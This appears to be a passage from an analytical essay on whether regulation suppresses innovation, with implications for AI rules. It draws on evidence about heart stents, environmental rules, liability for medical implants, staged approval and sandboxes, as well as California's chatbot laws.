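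With 12 extra months of trials, 76 new stents enter the market over the decade in the model if every maker carries on, but only 32 do if makers drop out whenever their expected profit doesn't cover the cost of the trial. Patients are still better off because the stents that makers abandon first are worse than average.

The best length of extra testing depends on the conditions. If trials cost five times as much and makers could drop out, the best policy would be no extra testing. If doctors began with half as much uncertainty, the best length would be a month at most. This fits Rogers's finding that easing the rules harmed safety least for old types of device, where there is less left to learn from testing. If doctors began with twice the uncertainty, the best length would be 18 to 19 months, and the gain would rise to 10–13%.

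European doctors also learn from American trials, and including this in the model lowers the gain from stricter European testing to 1.0–2.7%. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europe's surplus would have fallen by 6.4%.

Post-market oversight could in theory do better than either system. Grennan and Town found almost no evidence that European doctors learned from using stents, and they attributed this to the lack of systematic data linking each stent to the patient's outcome. If doctors could learn as much from such data as from trials, at no extra cost, the surplus would rise by 15–18%.

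Several features of the study limit how far it applies to AI. Every stent had passed a safety check, so the comparison shows the value of extra evidence on effectiveness, not what happens without safety rules. Heart specialists follow trial results closely, unlike most chatbot users. The model also takes the supply of new inventions as given, so it counts stents that makers abandoned before the longer trials but not those that nobody began to design because approval looked too expensive. Rogers's study of patents measured this second kind of loss.

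### The Porter hypothesis

Another version of the counterargument is that rules can prompt firms to invent things they would otherwise have neglected. Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, and Claas van der Linde made this argument about environmental regulation in 1995. They argued that a well-designed standard makes firms re-examine how they work, and that the resulting savings can cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it.

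Economists have since split this idea, the Porter hypothesis, into a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, regulation stimulates the kind of innovation it calls for, such as cleaner production methods. Under the strong form, those innovations are profitable enough to make the regulated firm more competitive than it would have been without the rule. The weak form can hold even if total innovation falls, since a firm may fund research on cleaner methods by cutting its other research.

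Many economists find the strong form puzzling, because a firm that could profit from an invention shouldn't need a law to make it try. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information and overlook savings. A firm may also hesitate to invest if rivals can copy the result. Laufer and colleagues give another reason with a model in which two companies can both gain from safety floors that neither would have kept to voluntarily.

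Reviews of the evidence mostly support the weak form. In a 2013 review of twenty years of research, Stefan Ambec and colleagues found fairly clear support for the weak form and mixed evidence on the strong form. In 2017 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules induce cleaner technology and have small effects on competitiveness, but that the benefits don't appear large enough to cover the regulated firms' costs. In a 2018 meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, the most common result was no significant effect on competitiveness or productivity. Positive results were more likely in studies of whole countries or regions than of single firms.

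Almost all of this research concerns pollution, which regulators can usually measure in tonnes. A rule can therefore set a target, such as halving emissions, and let firms choose how to meet it. This is harder for a chatbot that talks to distressed people, because there is no agreed unit for measuring any harm it does.

### When a rule requires the best technology

Many environmental laws, by contrast, required firms to install the best available technology. In his third regulatory paradox, Sunstein argued that this removes the reason to develop anything better, since a firm that invents a superior method can expect the regulator to make it compulsory at the firm's own expense.

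Suppose that a plant would emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and that the best available filter removes 80 of them for $1 million a year. The plant's engineers believe they could design a filter that removes 95 tonnes for $1.5 million. Under a rule that requires the best technology, success would cost the plant another $500,000 a year. Under a charge of $50,000 for each tonne emitted, the new filter would save $750,000 in charges and leave the plant $250,000 better off. (These figures are invented.)

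The paradox is weaker where specialist suppliers make the equipment, because a filter company gains if the regulator makes its new product compulsory. But suppliers invent what their customers want to buy, and a plant that must install a given filter mainly wants a cheaper one. In 2003 the economist David Popp found this pattern in American patents on scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. Before 1990, when the law in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, inventors filed more patents, but their inventions lowered operating costs without removing more pollution. After 1990, Congress let plants trade permits to pollute, and new patents improved the scrubbers' performance. The rule had influenced the direction of research as well as its amount, and the more useful inventions came when there were fewer patents.

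Regulators can also settle on the wrong technology early. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear reactors. American researchers were studying dozens of types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules were written around those types. Light water reactors came to dominate the world, although experts at the time did not think they were the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. The US Navy also contributed, since it had already chosen light water reactors for its submarines and paid for much of their development, but the rule made it harder for the alternatives to catch up.

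Bryan and Teodoridis see the same danger for AI. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models. A limit on model size might block larger models, which they suggest could prove easier to control and interpret. They also draw on the economist Joshua Gans's argument that penalising a technology with known harms and benefits may push firms towards another whose harms nobody has discovered yet. This displacement between technologies could make a rule self-defeating even if every firm obeyed it. Bryan and Teodoridis present it as a theoretical possibility and give no example from AI.

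### French firms with almost 50 employees

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen produced one of the few estimates of how much innovation a whole economy loses to regulation. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must, for example, set up a works council and share profits with their staff. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and less reason to invent anything that would require more workers.

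The three economists used official records on French firms and their patents. The share of firms that innovate generally rises with size, but it drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. When demand for a firm's exports rose for reasons outside its control, the firm usually innovated more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less. This is good evidence that the regulation causes the drop, since little else about having 49 employees would discourage invention.

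In a growth model of the whole economy, the regulation lowers total innovation by about 5.4%, and the welfare loss is equivalent to a 2.2% fall in consumption. About four-fifths of the loss comes from firms innovating less, and the rest from fewer firms starting up and too many staying small.

The rules' discouraging effect was also limited to incremental innovation, which the researchers identified partly by how often later patents cited it. A firm whose costs would jump if it grew has little use for a small improvement but may still pursue a large one. Similarly, a 2012 review by Knut Blind, cited in Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), found that strict rules tended to encourage radical innovation, while lenient rules tended to encourage gradual improvements.

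Labour law differs from product approval, so the 5.4% can't be carried over to AI rules, but the mechanism is relevant wherever a law has lighter rules for small firms. California's SB 53 reserves its full duties for AI developers with high revenue, and the AI Act allows firms with fewer than ten employees and a turnover below €2 million to run a simpler quality system. Such relief protects small firms but also gives them a reason to stay small. That incentive is probably weak under SB 53, because its extra duties cost little compared with the revenue at which they begin.

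### Other explanations for Europe's lag

Some writers deny that governments have to choose between regulation and innovation at all. Much of that debate is about Europe. In his speech at the Paris AI summit, JD Vance warned the EU that its regulations had left it "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, accepts that Europe lags but attributes the gap mainly to four other causes:

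- **Fragmented markets.** The EU has 24 official languages and 27 sets of national rules on matters such as consumer warranties and value-added tax. About 70% of European start-ups worth over $1 billion had to expand abroad early, against 50% of American ones.
- **Capital markets.** European start-ups have relied more on banks, which avoid risk. Venture capital in Europe shrinks by about half relative to the United States in the late, large funding rounds. American pension funds and universities supply much of the money there, while European pension funds face limits on such investments.
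- **Insolvency law.** Founders who fail in Europe have often stayed liable for their debts for years, which discourages risky ventures. In 2019 the EU had to tell its members to free honest entrepreneurs from their debts within three years.
- **Talent.** The United States has attracted more skilled immigrants, and Europe has no comparable policy for recruiting them.

Bradford's best evidence is about timing. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe regulated the internet lightly. A 2000 European law on online services shielded platforms from liability much as American law did, and the Commission opened its first competition case against Google only in 2010. No European equivalent of either company appeared in those years. This is strong evidence against the claim that recent European rules created the gap, including the version that the Cato Institute's Levine based on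 company valuations, but it doesn't show that the rules have had no effect since. The legal scholar Anupam Chander also argues that Europe's older rules on privacy and liability were already holding back its start-ups.

Her causes also overlap with regulation, since insolvency law, limits on pension funds, tax rules and immigration policy are all government rules. Her argument is therefore a better defense of digital regulation than of regulation in general. She acknowledges that the relative weight of the four causes is hard to measure. She makes a good point that without a common European law, companies would face 27 national ones.

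Bradford also reports evidence against her own position. Large American companies spent an average of $16 million on complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by May 2018, and small firms bore a heavier burden relative to their size. She also cites a 2022 study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, in which Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Bradford reasonably objects that some of the lost apps were probably copies. But nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so halving their number probably removed some good ones too.

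Her example of a company profiting from strict privacy is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether other companies' apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue then rose, while Meta expected to lose billions of dollars a year. But Apple made the change worldwide as a business decision. Much of its gain may also have been revenue taken from Meta, which isn't the same as creating something new.

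### The evidence that good rules cost nothing

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, goes further than Bradford in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), attacking the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win a race in AI. Abiri argues partly that leads in AI are too short to justify the sacrifice, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also disputes what the paper calls the low drag assumption, that oversight slows innovation too much for a country to accept. The evidence on this point is weaker than the paper's confident tone suggests.

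Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox for new products. Abiri reports that firms completing their tests there attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and also that joining raised funding by 15%. The smaller figure comes from an academic study, and the larger one probably reflects the regulator's selection of promising firms. Both figures compare sandbox firms with firms facing the ordinary rules, so they show the benefit of an easier route through regulation, not that regulated firms do better than unregulated ones.

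Abiri's other figures have similar problems. The claim that data standards cut IBM's processing time by about 60% comes from IBM itself and concerns an internal programme, not a law. The "early data from AI-specific regulation" includes a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth, but the question was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Abiri also cites the 2018 meta-analysis by Cohen and Tubb as proof that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, although it studied competitiveness and most often found no significant effect.

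Tesla is a better example of regulation shaping which innovations succeed. Abiri credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with starting the boom in electric cars. Carmakers that missed their targets could buy credits from those that beat them, and in 2020 Tesla earned about $1.6 billion from selling regulatory credits, more than twice its profit. The rules plainly helped to decide which firm succeeded, but they did so by making Tesla's rivals pay, and Tesla also had a large federal loan. The case is therefore stronger evidence that rules can influence the direction of innovation than that they can do so at no cost.

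Some of Abiri's facts support the critics. Baidu waited about six months for the security assessment of its chatbot ERNIE in China, and the American banking reforms of 2010 raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Abiri concludes that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do. That is reasonable, but it implies that a badly designed rule slows innovation.

In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) count only responsible innovation as innovation, so by their definition a rule that blocks a harmful product blocks no innovation. People may use the word that way, but this definition doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular rule will also block useful products.

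Their historical evidence is mostly about safety. The risk of a fatal accident on an American flight fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to 1 in 29 million, and they credit regulation. Better engines, radar and navigation also contributed, and the figures don't show whether aircraft makers invented more or less because of the rules. They also say that a court ruling against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, brought down the government, but the government resigned in January 2021 over a different scandal, about childcare benefits.

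Eguiluz and colleagues answer each complaint about the AI Act with a provision meant to address it, such as priority access to sandboxes for small firms. These provisions are legal promises rather than measured results, and the EU has since postponed the deadline for the national sandboxes. They also credit the GDPR with stimulating privacy technologies such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to data to hide individuals. Researchers invented differential privacy in 2006, twelve years before the GDPR applied, so the law can at most have encouraged its use.

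### Fewer projects and more value

Both sides can be right about the same rule, because it can reduce the number of projects while raising their total value. If 100 projects are worth 10 each on average, their total value is 1,000. A rule that eliminates 60 of them still raises the total if the remaining 40 are worth more than 25 each on average. For that to happen, the rule must remove mostly poor projects, or the testing it requires must make the good ones much more useful.

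Stents met both conditions. Critics therefore have to concede that a fall in launches or patents isn't a loss in itself, and that some of the products that never launched would have been worth little. Popp's findings on scrubbers support the same conclusion about patents.

Defenders have to concede that rules don't always remove the weakest projects. Rogers's results suggest that the FDA's strict rules had been holding back good ideas. The French labour laws reduced innovation in the economy without testing any product. The success of new apps is so hard to predict that a rule that halves their number can't be expected to spare the best.

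Nobody has yet measured both the AI projects lost to regulation and the value that regulation adds. Researchers could use hospital records on imaging software to run a test like Grennan and Town's, checking whether doctors use a program more as evidence about it accumulates. The obstacle is that few trials measure patient outcomes, as Abulibdeh and colleagues found.

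## When caution should come first and how it can be loosened

Longer trials of heart stents were worthwhile because doctors were unsure which stents worked and could find out from the trials. Whether to restrict an AI product in advance, and for how long, also depends on how regulators can learn about its harms. If they can learn through time or research, waiting allows a better-informed decision. If they can learn only from people using the product, a restriction also delays the knowledge they need to write good rules.

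Economists have modelled both cases. Their models are relevant to the third premise, about total harm, and the fourth, about whether a gap between regulated and less regulated products lasts. The models can show which conditions favor caution, but not whether a particular product meets them.

### The case for adopting slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched can't switch back, and they suffer more damage the more capable the technology has become. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less.

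At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster will happen. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

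A sector should switch to AI when this year's gain from switching exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value of everything it would lose afterwards. Sectors with little to lose should switch first. The others should follow as the risk fades, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

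Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. If a loss grows every year at rate *g* and people discount the future at rate *r*, its present value is 1/(*r* − *g*) times the first year's loss. With a discount rate of 4%, this multiple is about 71 if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and 500 if it improves by 3.8%. The benefits also grow faster, but a short delay loses only a small part of such a long-lasting benefit. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

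These figures aren't forecasts. The growth rate of 3.8% is so close to the discount rate that the distant future dominates the calculation, and the 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The advice reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, and faster improvement there is a reason to adopt sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first, since a use that is disastrous for society, such as spreading disinformation, can be profitable for the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that temporarily barring adoption in only the most dangerous sectors can be better than having no rule. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial.

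### Learning from use

Gans (2024) showed in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that much of this advice depends on the assumption that society learns simply by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". In his own model, a harm can come to light only when people use the product, and wider use makes discovery more likely. This is plausible for harms that depend on how people behave. For example, a study tool might do well in a short experiment but still leave students less motivated once every school has it.

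In an invented example, full use of a product brings a benefit of 4 in each of two periods, but there is a 50% chance that it also does damage of 10 in each period. The expected result of using it for one period is 4 − 5 = −1, so a regulator who could learn nothing more should keep it off the market.

Suppose first that research will settle the question by the second period. If the regulator waits, it can release the product only if the product proves safe, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Waiting is better than releasing the product immediately, which causes a loss of 1 in the first period and reduces the total to 1.

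Now suppose the regulator can learn whether the product is harmful only once people use it. The regulator learns nothing by waiting, so it faces the same bad odds in the second period and the result is 0. Immediate release still gives 1, so it is the better choice even though the regulator expects the product to do net harm at first.

| How the regulator learns | Can people stop using it? | Wait one period | Release to everyone now | Trial on a tenth of users |
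|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Research | No | 2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Use | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Use | No | 0 | −2 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that a trial on a tenth of users is enough to reveal the harm. If it is, the trial does far better than either alternative when regulators can learn only from use. Gans is less optimistic about small trials, because in his model the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people using the product. A trial on a tenth of users would detect a real harm only one time in ten. If the trial found nothing, the chance of harm would fall only from 50% to about 47%, but it would have to fall below 40% to justify release.

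The journal Economic Policy, which published a later version of the article, concluded from it in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* that the need to learn from use means the precautionary argument is "turned on its head". This holds for harms that people can stop once they discover them. When people can't stop the harm, Gans finds that even a regulator who expects the product to do more good than harm may have reason to start slowly.

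In these models, "reversible" means that society can stop using a product, even if its victims never recover. A company can switch off its own chatbot in a day, but that can't undo a user's suicide. Nobody can recall the weights of an open model once people have downloaded them.

Regulators also learn little from use unless somebody records what happens, and nobody did this systematically for stents in Europe. A regulator that allows early use to learn from it should require reports from the start.

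Neither model includes a less regulated substitute. In the example where research settles the question, some use might move outside the rule while the regulator waits. If a share *s* moves, and the outside version has an expected loss of 3 at full use, waiting is worth 2 − 3*s*, provided the regulator can stop outside use once research proves it harmful. Waiting is then better than immediate release only if less than a third of use moves.

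### Liability compared with taxes and bans

Thierer and other critics of approval rules would rather let people sue after harm occurs. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives theoretical support for this by comparing four tools for steering firms between two technologies, each of which may prove harmful. Liability does at least as well as a tax equal to the known harm, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst.

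Suppose that technology A produces 20 and is known to do damage of 17. Technology B produces 10 and has an even chance of doing damage of 17. Society gains 3 from A and an average of 1.5 from B, so A is the better choice. (These figures are invented.)

If the government bans A, firms move to B. They also move to B if it taxes A at 17, because they then keep 3 from A but all 10 from B. The government can't yet tax B because its harm is unproven. If firms must instead pay for whatever damage occurs, they expect to keep 3 from A and 1.5 from B, so they choose A. Liability keeps firms from moving to B because it covers harms that nobody has proven yet.

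This works only if firms can pay. If a firm can't pay more than the 10 it gets from B, it expects to pay 5 and keep 5, so it chooses B. An overconfident firm that thinks B has only a 10% chance of doing damage expects to keep 8.3, so it also chooses B. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, object to taxes on harm for a similar reason. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about the risks, and that regulators can't observe what developers believe.

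Gans accepts that bans become more attractive when the harm would exceed anything the technology could produce. He also softened his conclusion that liability and similar tools did better than advance restrictions, changing "most" scenarios in the abstract of the July 2024 draft to "many" in the revised abstract.

### How liability deterred makers of medical implants

Liability can also suppress innovation, even in products that have harmed nobody. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also reached the suppliers. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, so many stopped selling to implant makers.

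Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implant patents with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. They also fell relative to implant patents by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This is good evidence that liability risk caused the decline, because lawsuits over jaw implants had little to do with the technical prospects of heart valves.

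In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

Other evidence on liability is more favorable. A study of large American firms in the 1980s found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo later found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits reduced launches of new devices of the same type but did not slow firms' patenting, and seemed to lead to safer devices. This fits Rogers's suggestion that liability can replace review.

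Galasso and Luo think suppliers to AI start-ups could react in the same way. A start-up that builds a therapy app on a large company's model may be unable to pay for a serious harm, so victims would have reason to sue the large company. That company could protect itself by refusing to supply therapy apps, which might leave users with general chatbots. Liability could therefore cause the same displacement that its supporters blame on approval rules.

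### Harm beyond what a firm can pay

Suppose a firm worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $100 million would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so for society the safeguard is worth ten times its cost. But the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20 million. If it thinks only about money, it won't buy the safeguard, even if courts reliably award damages.

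Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, since an insurer with more money would charge for the risk or insist on the safeguard. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from companies' liability policies.

Penalties can also discourage firms from looking for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, model a firm that can investigate its product's dangers before launch, though this diverts resources from developing the product. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, discovering a harm can only expose the firm to a fine. If the regulator bans such products and imposes the maximum fine for any known harm, the firm earns nothing whether or not the harm is known. Figueroa and colleagues therefore suggest treating firms leniently when they disclose a danger. US aviation regulators have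 long done this for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they promptly report it to a confidential scheme run by NASA.

The case for restricting a product in advance is strongest when research can reveal the harm, nobody can undo the release, and the damage would exceed what the developer could pay. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon meets all three conditions. The case is weaker for a wellbeing chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, because the maker can withdraw it and some of its effects appear only after long use. Testing the chatbot for dangerous answers to suicidal users before launch still makes sense, since the tests are cheap and the harm can be permanent.

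### Approval in stages

Regulators can approve a product in stages. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, provided the maker then runs trials to confirm that patients benefit. Patients get the drugs sooner, but the value of the approval depends on those trials. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed that patients lived longer or better in only 20, yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants early approval.

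A regulator can reverse a staged approval, as California did with Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise had progressed from testing with a safety driver to carrying passengers without one. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying, among other reasons, that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, so in this case the rule did not push the cars into another state.

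Loosening usually takes longer because nobody has to act. The FDA needed nearly ten years to move contact lenses to a less strict class. A rule could state from the start what evidence would relax it, such as a set number of miles driven with a crash rate below a given level, and when the regulator must decide. Rogers found that easing the rules on young devices may lead to more serious injuries, which suggests that evidence should trigger the loosening and the deadline should only force a review.

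### Approved plans for software updates

A maker normally needs new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety. AI software can change far more often than an implant. A typical 510(k) review takes about five months, so a firm that updated its software every three months would have a newer version ready before the FDA had cleared the previous one. Levine's objection to approving every alteration is strongest for software that changes this often.

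The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which a device maker submits with its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will manage the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Congress explicitly authorized this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

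Caption Health, whose software guides people through taking ultrasound images of the heart, was an early user of such a plan. The FDA authorised the software with its plan in February 2020. There seems to be no published study of whether updates made under these plans are as safe as those the FDA reviews individually.

The plans reduce the cost of compliance, which keeps makers within the rules and weakens the first premise. But they work only for changes that a maker can describe in advance. Retraining a general chatbot may alter its answers to thousands of kinds of questions, and no plan could list them all.

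### Sandboxes

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a sandbox (a supervised trial) can be the best policy in their model. The regulator either allows release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is, whereas a tax fails without that knowledge.

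Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a regulator that can't see what a developer is privately learning. Under a less strict scheme, weak but growing optimism may lead the developer to continue while the possible damage to the public rises without limit. They recommend letting the developer proceed freely up to a fixed quota, then stopping it. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the quota over time.

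Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the regulatory sandbox for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. Funding rose 15% for firms that joined the British scheme, which suggests that investors value it but doesn't show whether it reduced harm to customers.

Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this as the kind of trial their model predicts. The partners also used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws, so learning about its risks was only part of the purpose.

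A sandbox with few users can miss rare harms. If no serious incident occurs among *n* users, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 1,000 users without an incident is consistent with a rate of almost 3 per 1,000, which would mean nearly 3,000 incidents among a million users. Sandboxes are good at finding common problems, but regulators need incident reports after release to find rare ones. Even so, a sandbox like the one the MHRA opened for mental health tools in November 2026 might have given Slingshot an option besides full device approval or withdrawal.

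### Rules based on what a product does

A rule based on function is harder to escape than one based on intended use. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A company therefore can't avoid the law by calling its chatbot a wellness product or a general assistant.

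Operators must have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must, at least every three hours, tell the user to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The law imposes the same modest duties on an app like Ash and, probably, on ChatGPT, so it gives users and developers little reason to move from one to the other. It avoids the cost of a full device review for every general chatbot but provides much less assurance that any of them works. No one has measured the law's effect yet. Operators must begin reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027, and their reports must include how often they referred users to crisis services.

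### Building capacity before imposing duties

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now and prepare to regulate it well later. They think that AI may bring changes as large as those of the industrial revolution within ten years, but that nobody can yet predict its abilities or dangers in detail. Governments take years to hire experts and set up secure ways of testing models and sharing information. If they start only once the danger is obvious, they may regulate hastily and badly, as legislators have often done after disasters.

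Winter and Bullock want developers to report safety information to governments, publish what they can without revealing trade secrets, and eventually submit to audits. They also want protection for whistleblowers and more government testing. They think these measures would burden companies very little. Under a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, they say, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

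They also recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly the threshold would have become outdated, but it illustrates the risk of fixing a number in law.

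The British and American government testing institutes have put this approach into practice by testing models together before release and sharing their findings. Such work can reveal a danger, but a government without the power to delay a release must then rely on the company to act. Frances Kelsey's doubts about thalidomide kept it off the American market only because the FDA could hold up an application.

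Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money. A supporter of precaution could use the same reasoning to justify slowing AI down, since the stakes would also far outweigh the losses from delay. Winter and Bullock reply that delay could sacrifice equally large benefits, such as help in preventing a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue their research anyway. Spending on testing carries neither risk, which is the best argument for doing it first. But their strategy relies on governments noticing a serious danger in time to act, and for open-weight models that means before release.
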